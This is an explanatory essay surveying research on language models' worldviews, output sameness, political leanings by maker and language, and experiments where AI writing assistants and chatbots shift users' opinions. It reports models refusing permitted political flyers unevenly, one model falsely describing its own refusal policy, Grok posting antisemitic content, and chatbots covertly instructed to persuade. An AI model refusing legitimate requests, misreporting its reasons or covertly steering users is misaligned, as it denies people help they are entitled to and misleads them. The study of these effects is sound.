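All eight models agreed that people are equal and interdependent, that human nature has both a rational and an irrational side, and that life is worth living. Asked whether political and economic systems generally reward merit, produce arbitrary outcomes, or concentrate power and resources unfairly, all eight chose the last. The mill owner would presumably have chosen merit, and so would the woman if she believes what her town believes about the poor.

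Lopez-Sola and colleagues report agreement on about half of the positions (53 of 119). They count a position as agreed if every model chose it every time or if no model ever did. A single question with three options can therefore add three agreed positions, one that every model chose and two that none did. Some options, such as the view that people with a fundamentally different way of life should be punished or changed, would probably attract few respondents of any kind. No large group of people has taken this questionnaire, so we cannot tell whether eight people would have agreed more or less than the eight models.

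The models' agreement is also poor evidence that their shared positions are right. Their makers trained them on overlapping text, trained some of them on other models' output, and used similar post-training methods. In the mill town, a hundred residents who share an opinion about the poor are not a hundred independent witnesses if they all got it from one newspaper. Whatever the reason for the agreement, a user who switches from one of these chatbots to another in search of a different view of political systems will probably not find one.

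The models disagreed mainly about whether morality has a source beyond human beings, whether the community's interests should come before the individual's, whether tradition is a reliable source of knowledge, whether causal mechanisms best explain complex events, and whether prayer, ritual or magic can bring about change. Only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B ever put the community first. Both come from Chinese companies, but two models are too few to show that this is the reason.

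The models' split over tradition is the closest the questionnaire comes to the dispute between Gadamer and the Enlightenment. A model can answer that tradition is not a source of knowledge even though it learned everything from text that earlier writers left behind. Gadamer would have said that many Enlightenment authors likewise rejected tradition while drawing their own knowledge from it.

Averaged across questions, two runs of the same model gave different answers 13% of the time, and runs of two different models did so 22% of the time. Runs of Claude Opus 5 differed only 5% of the time. Runs of DeepSeek V4 Flash differed 21% of the time, almost as often as runs of two different models. A single run of DeepSeek V4 Flash would therefore be a poor guide to the answers the next user would get.

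### One model before and after post-training

The models' low scores on the first questionnaire could come from their training text or from the post-training that companies do afterwards. To separate these explanations, Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, one that had only learned to predict text and one that had also gone through post-training. The first version scored within the human range on Good, Safe and Alive and slightly below it on Enticing. The second scored clearly lower on Good, Safe and Alive, near the average of the eight models, but about the same on Enticing.

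The researchers suggest that learning to be harmless may be responsible. A model that has practised looking for danger in thousands of requests may come to describe the whole world as dangerous. Consistent with this, they cite an experiment in which Kim and colleagues removed the internal pattern that makes small Llama and Gemma models refuse requests, and the models' answers to surveys of belief moved closer to people's.

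This explanation is plausible, but it rests mainly on a single pair of models. Meta's post-training combined several methods, and the comparison cannot show which of them lowered the scores or whether other companies' methods have the same effect. The experiments by Bhatia and Liu and their colleagues give better evidence about causes because they changed the training data and measured the effect on the model's values.

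The first version's human-like scores also need caution because they could partly be noise. A respondent who picked replies at random would average 2.5 on every scale. If the human range means one standard deviation either side of the mean, 2.5 falls inside it for Safe and Alive and only just below it for Good. The first version's answers also varied so much between runs that the researchers questioned it twenty times instead of ten. Even if noise accounts for part of the resemblance to people, the drop after post-training would still need explaining.

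### How far an assigned identity moves the answers

An operator can give a model a persona before a user types anything. To test the effect, the researchers repeated the questionnaires after telling the models, in one sentence, that they were an AI agent, a philosopher, a tax accountant, or a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes.

These sentences barely changed the scores for Good, Safe, Enticing and Alive. The AI agent and philosopher roles had no effect on them, and the two accountant roles had small effects. The effects on the 42 questions were larger. As philosophers, the models more often answered that reality has a spiritual dimension. As tax accountants, they moved towards favouring hierarchical authority and putting human needs above those of other living things. The tax evader role changed the most positions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not take on that role, and replied in every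 recorded attempt that it was not such an accountant.

A longer instruction had more effect. The researchers wrote a 171-word prompt about mindfulness, emptiness, the unity of all things and boundless care, ideas familiar from Buddhist texts. With this prompt, more than half of the 119 positions shifted at least somewhat, and the models described the world as safer and more alive. These two increases were 0.58 and 0.63 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), which psychologists usually call medium effects.

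Conversation also changed the answers. The researchers had two copies of a model exchange 60 messages, then gave the model the questionnaires with the conversation still in its context. All four scores rose towards the human mean. The models also became more likely to answer that moral standards are relative and that nature has some form of awareness.

So the survey measured the models' default outlook, before anyone had told them anything. A few words about a model's job barely change its general outlook but can change its views on authority or nature. A church that wants its chatbot to answer in light of scripture would probably need to write more than one sentence of instructions.

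### From a ticked box to an answer

A model's survey answers matter to the woman in the mill town only if they also shape what it tells her, and there are several reasons to doubt that they reliably do.

Many of the questions force a choice. One asks whether the individual or the community should generally take priority when their interests conflict, with no option for "it depends on the conflict". A chatbot that would discuss both sides with a user has to pick one. Claude Haiku 4.5, which the researchers also tried, answered all 42 questions when given only the questions. After a long conversation with a copy of itself, it declined all 42 on the grounds that it could not confidently defend positions on contested questions.

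The survey's format may also have affected the results. The researchers switched off extended reasoning, and their answer form made each model select an option before explaining it. Liu and colleagues found that models which reasoned before answering leaned less heavily towards the majority in their training data, so the eight models might have agreed less with reasoning switched on.

Questions that allow several choices have the opposite weakness. One asks what most determines the outcomes of a person's life, and its options include the person's own choices, luck, fate, social structures and divine will. A model may select all three explanations of the woman's poverty. But when it answers her, it has to put one first, and that one frames the reply. The questionnaire records which explanations a model endorses, but gives little evidence of which it would emphasize in an ordinary reply.

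Lopez-Sola and colleagues looked for a link between the models' stated positions and their behaviour. They sent the models dangerous requests under the various prompts and compared changes in the share of safe replies with changes in worldview. Changes in safe replies correlated most strongly with a shift towards moral relativism, at 0.66, but this was the largest of 39 correlations and the researchers did not correct for selecting it. The same shift was also associated with more refusals of harmless requests, so it may only reflect a general tendency to refuse. The researchers treat the analysis as exploratory and suggest that tests on a model's internal workings could show whether its stated positions guide anything beyond its survey answers.

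### Comparison with the World Values Survey

The 42 questions have no human answers for comparison, but the World Values Survey has many. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) describes it as a large cross-national programme that has measured people's social, political, moral and cultural values in repeated waves, most recently from 2017 to 2022. According to Lopez-Sola and colleagues, The Economist gave this survey to 25 frontier models. It published the results on 25 June 2026 in a briefing headlined "AI models' values are very different from most people's".

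That design uses 25 models and human respondents in many countries, so it avoids two weaknesses of the worldview survey, which tested few models and compared them with a mostly American group. The models still aren't independent of one another, and the questions are still fixed. "Most people" is also a difficult standard because countries differ widely on the survey's questions. A model could be far from the world average but close to one country's.

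In 2023, Durmus and colleagues used the World Values Survey to study language models. The same year, Santurkar and colleagues studied whose opinions such models reflect, and found that training on people's preferences moved a model's stated opinions further from the public's. Companies have long since replaced the models in both studies, but the comparison of Llama's two versions shows a similar pattern for beliefs about the world.

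### Whether open-ended answers converge

Most users ask models to write or explain something, not to answer multiple-choice questions. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 such requests with no single right answer from real chatbot conversations, and chose 100 for a detailed test. They tested more than 70 models, 25 of which are covered in the paper's main text. Each model answered each request 50 times, at settings that allow a good deal of randomness.

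To compare so many answers, they used a program that turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. For two answers with embeddings *a* and *b*,

similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|),

where *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of matching numbers and |*a*| is the length of *a* as a vector. Identical texts score 1, and texts on unrelated subjects usually score not far above 0.

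When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity of its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Answers paired at random from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Some of the overlap was word for word. Models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both used the phrase "with bold, eye-catching" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. Jiang and colleagues concluded that different models independently arrive at similar ideas, and warned that people who see such answers every day may come to think more alike.

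Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues argued in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026) that random pairs are too easy a comparison. An answer about an invented religion and an answer about oxygen in the air share no topic or vocabulary, so any two sensible answers to the same question will be more alike than those two. They proposed using pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas instead. If one model writes that time is a river and another that time is a thief, the answers share a topic, a rough length and a tone, but most people would say they express different ideas.

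Using the original study's data, Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs of answers giving different ideas in response to the same request have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceed 0.8. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same request. The shared request doesn't explain all of it, because ordinary pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. This comparison may understate the convergence, since models also wrote the pairs with different ideas, and their answers may share a style that people's answers would not.

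This matters particularly for frames. An answer that blames the woman's poverty on her choices and one that blames her landlord would both mention wages, rent and her 40-hour week, and both would probably be sympathetic, so they could easily score 0.7 or more. Because a high score doesn't show that two chatbots give her the same explanation, someone would have to read the answers and record which cause each one puts first.

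Schaeffer and colleagues did something similar for metaphors. The original study's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time, whose answers reportedly fell into two groups, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues used a language model to label what each answer compared time to. Of 750 new answers from 15 models, 80.5% used a river and 13.6% a weaver. Other comparisons included sculptors, pickpockets and glaciers, and some answers offered several metaphors. Of 2,150 answers from the original study, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used anything to do with weaving.

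Schaeffer and colleagues are right that the responses form one dominant metaphor with a long tail, not two groups. But the correction is not much comfort to anyone worried about sameness, because a user who asks once for a metaphor for time is still very likely to get a river. Time was also a favourable example for the original study, since it was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

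The long tail makes a remedy easier because the models can already produce the rarer answers. Instructing the model to be a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid whatever most models would write, reduced the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. However, the number of different ideas did not rise significantly, and more answers were unclassifiable. A company could add such instructions without troubling its users, but they have been tested only on metaphors, not on explanations of poverty.

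Neither study had human answers to the same requests. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may only be repeating a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Two other studies did compare models with people. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave standard creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. One test asks for unusual uses of an object such as a fork, and another for ten words as unrelated as possible. The answers are bare lists, so a shared writing style can do little to make them look alike. The main comparison used one model per family, seven in all. Individually, the models did at least as well as people, but their answers resembled one another much more than people's did. Telling the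 models to be creative reduced this difference only slightly.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compares people's and models' answers to 390 open-ended requests in 13 languages. The people were volunteers who had answered the requests for an earlier public dataset, and the models were 23 whose weights anyone can download. Answers from two different people had an average similarity of 0.657, compared with 0.750 for answers from two different models. The models were more alike than the people in every language except Basque, where they were less alike. Models that translated well into a language also tended to write less varied answers in it, so better coverage of smaller languages may not bring more variety.

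Each request had only about three human answers, and the models' answers were roughly four times as long. To check whether length mattered, Davey and colleagues cut the texts to 500 characters. This made almost no difference, but they ran the check only on repeated answers from one model. They also tested none of the leading commercial systems. Their result still provides the comparison missing from the earlier dispute, and it favors convergence, though by a much smaller margin than random pairs had suggested. Repeated answers from a single model were the most alike, at 0.857. By this measure, a user gets more variety from asking a second chatbot than from asking the first one again, but less than from asking another person.

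## Models from different countries and owners judge the same public figures

A user who wants a second opinion could also ask a chatbot from another country. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (2026; first version 2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models from eight countries about 3,991 public figures.

The American models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Grok 1.5, an experimental Gemini and two versions of Llama. The Chinese models were DeepSeek V2.5, Qwen 2.5, Baichuan 2 and Baidu's ERNIE 4.0 Turbo, and the Russian models were GigaChat, YandexGPT and Vikhr. The other six came from France, Germany, Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The researchers collected the answers in November and December 2024, so the results are for models that companies have since replaced.

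### From a description to a score

The names came from Pantheon, a database of notable people that draws on Wikipedia. Most were politicians, soldiers or activists, and all were born after 1850. The researchers questioned each model in whichever of the six official United Nations languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish) it supported.

1. They asked the model for a description, for example "Tell me about Edward Snowden", and gave no hint that they were interested in its opinion.
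2. They pasted the description into a new conversation with the same model, told it that "someone" had written the text, and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden. The model had to choose one of five replies, from "very negative" to "very positive".
3. They turned the reply into a number from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.25.
4. GPT-4 labelled each person with political causes, using the English Wikipedia summary. There were 61 labels, covering such things as human rights, nationalisation and attitudes to the European Union. The researchers then averaged each model's scores over everyone who had a given label.

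Claude described Snowden's leaks and the American espionage charges against him, and noted that some people call him a hero and others a traitor. Claude then rated this description as neutral.

This is closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire, because people ask chatbots who somebody is. But each model graded its own text, so a high score may mean that the description was flattering or that the model tends to rate text as favorable. A single outside judge would have graded all the descriptions by the same standards, though those standards would have been the judge's own.

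Buyl and colleagues collected 307,307 answers and kept 257,417, discarding refusals and descriptions that did not match the person's Wikipedia summary. When asked in Russian about the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, for example, GigaChat declined to answer, saying that it didn't like changing the subject but that this was "one of those times". A model that refuses to describe politically sensitive people can therefore look more even-handed in these scores than it is.

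### Differences by region, company and language

The researchers identified the main lines of disagreement with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of scores varies most. One direction, running from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, accounted for 54.7% of the variation. Another, running from criticism of China to support for free markets and a world with several great powers, accounted for 11.3%.

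Answers in English, French and Spanish lay towards the progressive end, and answers in Arabic, Chinese and Russian towards the nationalist end. Gemini was among the most progressive models, as was Teuken, a German model whose makers wanted it to reflect European values. Jais, from the United Arab Emirates, and Silma, from Saudi Arabia, were the most nationalist. Western models rated people associated with equality, minority groups and human rights relatively favourably. The two Arab models gave such people lower scores, though two models are weak evidence about a whole region.

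Ratings differed most between Chinese models answering in Chinese and American models answering in English. Most of the people the American models rated much higher were Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while most of those the Chinese models rated much higher were Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Both the language and the maker differ in this comparison, so it can't show how much each contributed.

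Models from companies in the same country also differed. Among American models answering in English, Gemini favoured people associated with inclusion and sustainability, while Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Claude and GPT-4o resembled Grok, and the Llama models resembled Gemini. This grouping fits poorly with the paper's title, because few people would have expected OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to resemble Elon Musk's if models simply reflected their creators' beliefs.

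Baidu's ERNIE was more favourable to China and Russia, while Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to the United States and Europe. Buyl and colleagues suggest that the two Chinese models may differ because Baidu sells mainly at home and Alibaba wants Qwen to do well in international rankings. If so, a model reflects its maker's customers at least as much as its maker's convictions. The researchers did not try to establish causes, since most companies disclose too little about how they build their models.

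All these differences are relative. Models answering in Arabic and Chinese gave higher scores overall, so the researchers looked for people or causes that a group of models rated unusually high or low relative to its other scores. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the effects may be fairly small in isolation but could matter given how widely people will use these models (Dolan, 2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*).

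### Whether the language matters more than the model

A Russian study found that the language of a question affects the answer more than the choice of model does, according to *Российские ученые изучили культурный код ИИ* ("Russian scientists have studied the cultural code of AI"), an article in the magazine *Profile* (Герцен, 2026). The study also found that models absorb the values of the people who train them, especially during post-training, and that GigaChat and YandexGPT reproduce the Russian context more accurately than foreign models.

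Buyl and colleagues agree that a model's origin and its language both influence its judgments, but they do not rank the two and would have had difficulty doing so. YandexGPT, for example, supports only Russian and English, so Russian text probably makes up much of its training data, and the effect of its Russian origin is hard to separate from the effect of its language.

Whether the model or the language matters more also depends on which ones are compared. Claude and GPT-4o gave similar judgements, so switching from English to Chinese could easily matter more than switching between those two models. The reverse can also happen, as in a quick check by iva, a user of the forum LessWrong. Iva put 21 politically sensitive questions about China to Qwen3 in English and Chinese, and judged 19 of the answers in each language to favour the Chinese Communist Party. On a matching set about Russia,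 GigaChat 3 gave three pro-Russian answers in Russian and apparently none in English. Claude wrote the questions and analysed the replies, so the exact counts deserve little weight, but the language made no visible difference for Qwen3.

Researchers at Skolkovo, a Russian technology centre, gave models a standard questionnaire for comparing national cultures and also found that the results shifted with the language. They thought this weakened any conclusion about a model's own culture. With a more precise method, they still found significant differences between the Russian models and those from the United States and China.

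Language may affect how a model explains poverty as well as how it judges a politician. Dolan describes research from the MIT Sloan School of Management in which models paid more attention to relationships and context when answering in Chinese, and were more individualistic and analytical in English. If that pattern extends to questions about wages, the woman who works full time might hear more about her family and neighbours in Chinese and more about her own choices in English.

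### Protest flyers, limericks and opinions about leaders

In July 2026, several news outlets ran stories like Euronews' *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026). They were reporting on the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board rules on disputed posts on Meta's platforms, and Meta funds it through a trust. One of the ten models the study tested was Meta's, but Meta had no part in the research.

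The Board questioned the models in March 2026, so they are newer than those in the study by Buyl and colleagues. It chose five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). For each, it asked about a named leader, an office, an institution and the government as a whole. It used seven requests, all in English, and repeated each one five times. Two were for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three were for a yes-or-no opinion, and two were for material that justified or depicted violence.

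On average, the ten models refused to write 34% of the flyers and limericks about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. Their refusal rates varied widely. These are the figures for eight of the models.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
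| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand. When it declined to write one against Turkey's president, it wrote that it made no such material about any political figure, "regardless of country", which was untrue given the flyers against Trump and Charles. The Board notes that a model's explanation of its own refusal is poor evidence of the cause.

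The headline overstates these results. Three of the five permissive cases were Japan, Taiwan and Chile, so the comparison was not between Western leaders and the rest. When asked for opinions, the models refused equally often for both groups (41%), but when they answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting a government in the permissive group. They were also more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government, but this was often advice about safety. Of the 232 such answers about restrictive governments, 133 included reasoning that mentioned risk, compared with 18 of 145 about permissive ones.

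The wording of the requests probably explains part of the gap. The flyer request began by stating that there was a protest in a particular place, such as Saudi Arabia. A model could reasonably infer that someone would hand the flyer out there and might go to prison for it. Most models did refuse flyers more often than limericks, which carry less of that risk. The Board warns that demonstrators in Brisbane may get less help with a protest against China. It sent its requests from Australia, but the prompt didn't mention Australia. A request for a flyer to use in Brisbane would have tested the warning directly.

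The available text may also contribute. Models are trained on text about Thailand's law against insulting its king, and Gemini 3 Pro cited that law when it refused. Taiwan has no comparable restriction, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the critical requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% of those about the other four permissive places. Its refusals seem to depend on how sensitive a subject is as well as on what the local law forbids.

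But Gemini 3 Flash refused nothing, while Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of requests for the restrictive places. Both models come from Google and received identical requests, so neither the wording nor the text can explain the difference. Something in how Google built or trained them must differ, whether or not anyone intended this result. The Board leaves the cause open. It estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times higher for the restrictive group, but with only ten places to compare, the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 2.75 to 27).

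The opinions were also clearly linked to one model's country of origin. DeepSeek-V3 answered all 60 opinion questions about China, and every answer favoured the authorities. DeepSeek-R1 favoured the authorities in 84% of its answers about China but in only 2% of those about Turkey, so it did not simply favour repressive governments. The Board ran these models on Google's cloud service, mainly on servers in the United States, which suggests that the models keep this leaning when hosted outside China.

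### China's content rule

DeepSeek is subject to a Chinese regulation that openly states the values AI services must follow. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023, and Article 4 requires providers and users to "uphold core socialist values" (坚持社会主义核心价值观). It forbids content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, damages the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. It also forbids material that many other countries restrict, such as the promotion of terrorism and ethnic hatred.

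The Chinese Communist Party lists twelve core values: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship. An American company could adopt most of these values without changing its model. The model's interpretive frame comes from whoever decides what "democracy" or "harmony" requires in a particular answer, and in China that is the state.

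In 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued guidance that made the rule testable, and a national standard on the same subject followed in November 2025. Under the 2024 guidance, a developer keeps a list of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first list and no more than 5% of the second, which covers topics such as China's political system, history and national heroes. A developer therefore can't comply by making its model refuse every question about China, which may be one reason why DeepSeek-V3 answered every opinion question about the country.

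The training text may also explain the difference. Material that the Chinese state scripts for its media appears in models' training data, and further training on such material makes a model more favourable to China's leaders. The Interim Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but a developer that trains one model for every market will spread some of their effects to other countries.

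The Russian legislator Anton Gorelkin wants something similar. He says that Russia's national models should understand the country's shared outlook, humour and memes (Алешин, 2026, *Горелкин рассказал о соперничестве ИИ-моделей на уровне культурного кода*).

### The owner's corrections to Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI has changed Grok's political answers in public view. In June 2025 a user asked Grok whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016. Grok answered that right-wing violence had been more frequent and deadlier. Musk called this a "major fail", wrote that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and said he was working on it.

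In early July, xAI added to its published standing instructions for Grok, telling it to treat subjective views from the media as biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI deleted posts and removed the line about politically incorrect claims, and later blamed other instructions that an update had activated.

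Two days later Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk apologised for the answer and promised a fix. He soon changed Grok so that it gave low birth rates as the threat instead, a subject he often posts about.

*The New York Times* put 41 political questions to Grok under successive versions of its instructions. By 11 July, the answers to more than half had moved to the right, mostly on government and the economy, but about a third had moved to the left, many of them on social issues. An owner evidently cannot move every answer in the same direction with a few lines of instruction. These changes also cannot explain what Buyl and colleagues found about Grok, because they had tested it more than six months earlier.

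### What a frame's origin can show

Habermas would have had reason to be suspicious in both cases. DeepSeek-V3's 60 favourable answers are weak evidence about China's government, much as the mill town's agreement was weak evidence about its poor, because a Chinese company could hardly have released a model that gave 60 unfavourable answers, whatever the government deserved.

The answers may still be true. Llama 4 Maverick, which comes from a company under no such rule, advised against supporting the Communist Party, but its reasoning included the claim that the party had lifted hundreds of millions of people out of poverty. That claim would be no less true if DeepSeek-V3 had produced it. Musk's complaint about "legacy media" has the same weakness. Even if Grok had learned its answer about political violence from slanted newspapers, we would still have to count the attacks and deaths to find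 out whether it was right.

Powerful people, as well as their critics, can raise suspicions about a model's origins. Парламентская газета's *Путин указал на опасность обученной на чужих ценностях ИИ-модели* (2026) reports Vladimir Putin's warning, on 26 November, that a model trained on foreign values quietly suggests those values to millions of people. Buyl and colleagues' findings partly support his warning, and his interest in promoting Russian models does not refute it. But even if the warning is correct, it doesn't follow that the foreign values are wrong or that Russian ones would serve those people better.

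De Bie proposes treating AI companies somewhat like the press. He told Dolan that liberal democracies protect newspapers' freedom rather than requiring them to be neutral, and he thinks regulators should likewise prevent AI monopolies and leave the models' outlooks alone. This would help users who can reach models with different outlooks and who think to compare them. It would help less in mainland China, where every AI service offered to the public falls under the same rule. A user there could still notice that Qwen and ERNIE give different judgments about Europe, but probably wouldn't find a local chatbot that would argue against the party.

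## Experiments on whether users take over a model's frame

A model imposes a frame on people only if its answers change how they write or think. A chatbot that never argues against the party, for example, may not change its users' opinions. Suppose the woman who works full time asks a chatbot why she is poor, and it answers that she has a "skills gap". She may use the phrase in her next job application without changing her beliefs. She may come to agree that she should retrain. Or she may keep her opinions but stop wondering what her employer could afford to pay. Researchers have measured changes in wording and opinion fairly well, but have barely begun to measure changes in which questions people think are worth asking.

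### Indian and American essays

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, studied wording. They recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans, all lifelong residents of their country, through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Each participant wrote four short texts in English: three about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave.

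The researchers randomly chose 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to see suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o as they typed. Each suggestion was at most ten words long, and the writer could accept it with the tab key or keep typing. Although the researchers did not tell the model to favour American culture, the first food it suggested to Indian writers was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

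The researchers measured similarity by turning each text into an embedding and comparing every Indian text with every American text on the same topic. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 when nobody had suggestions and 0.54 when everybody did. Texts by people from the same country also became more alike, but the increase was smaller.

A higher similarity score could come from a change in either group's writing, so the researchers compared Indians who had suggestions with Americans who had none, and then did the reverse. Similarity rose by 0.22 standard deviations when only the Indians had suggestions and by 0.12 when only the Americans did, so the Indians' writing seems to have changed more. Both increases are small, and the researchers report no test of the difference between them. Their significance tests also treat every pair of texts as separate evidence, although each text appears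 in at least two dozen pairs, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

A second method gave a similar result. A simple program that guessed each writer's country from the embedding was right 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. On the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Guessing "Indian" every time would have been right 55% of the time. The emails were requests for leave, which seldom mention food or festivals, so the suggestions must have changed more than the choice of subject.

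Some of the essays also suggest a change of frame. One Indian participant who wrote about Diwali unaided described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with the family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who wrote with AI suggestions, mentioned cleaning the house to welcome prosperity, but ended with family gatherings, gifts and a time "filled with happiness and warmth". The first essay mainly describes a religious observance, while the second mainly describes a party. However, different people wrote them, and the researchers picked them as illustrations.

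With suggestions, Indians took 35% less time per text (180 seconds instead of 278) and Americans 30% less (161 instead of 232). The difference between these reductions was not statistically significant. The paper's summary says that Americans gained more speed, but this is true only of the time saved per accepted suggestion. Indian writers accepted more suggestions and had to edit them more often, and the model supplied 53% of their text, compared with 42% of the Americans'. This heavier use may partly explain why their writing shifted more.

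Wording taken from an AI can also mislead readers about a writer whose opinions have not changed. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 2,939 people write paragraphs about politics with and without AI, then showed the paragraphs to 11,091 readers who did not know which ones were written with AI. Writers seemed more opinionated, competent and socially privileged when they used AI. The writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text after learning about them.

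### Autocomplete that argues for one side

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment on opinion, in which 1,506 people wrote a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue one side. The assistant's slant appeared in their posts and then in their answers to a survey.

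*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two later experiments by members of the same team. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. Some wrote alone, some received autocomplete suggestions in favour of testing, and some read a list of the same arguments before they started. Those who received the suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's side, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. Reading the list beforehand had a weaker effect. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words.

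The second experiment recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks before the writing task, so the researchers could see how much each person's opinion changed. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it breaches the American constitution. Opinions again shifted towards the assistant's position. Telling people about the bias, whether before or after the task, made no difference. About three-quarters of those given the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". The researchers measured the shift only shortly after the task, so they cannot say how long it lasted.

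More specific warnings may work better. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A prominent "AI-generated" label did not change this, unsurprisingly, since almost everyone already knew they were talking to a machine. But when they also showed people the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would take and its orders to hide its aim, support rose by only 6.3 points.

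*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar result. Before a conversation about economics, some of its 2,144 American participants read a warning that ChatGPT might be biased. One version of the warning showed OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from the party the participant opposed. Both studies used open conversation about a single topic, so their warnings might be less effective against suggestions that appear mid-sentence.

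Slanted models can also change people's decisions, at least in hypothetical scenarios. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 Americans to play a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans. Democrats who consulted a conservative version of GPT-3.5 cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average. Participants who noticed the bias shifted their allocations just as much as those who did not.

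### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the topic and made sure that people met the model's arguments. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people choose their own topics, as ordinary users do. They built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and gave American voters four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks.

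For one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used the chatbot without these instructions. At the end, users in one of these groups each had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

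| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for 1,500 dollars a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The covert effect was only just distinguishable from zero, and the one-point change in support for the payment could not be distinguished from zero. One reason is that basic income seldom came up. It appeared in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page to create more openings. But Velez and colleagues estimate that even people who received the argument moved by only 0.068 standard deviations, so scarcity doesn't explain everything. The passages that named basic income came to about 54 words per conversation,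 compared with 212 in the open group, and a passing remark is probably less convincing than a sustained case.

The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended. A side experiment gives better evidence of how long such effects last. In it, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that took a favourable view of it. The conversations shifted opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

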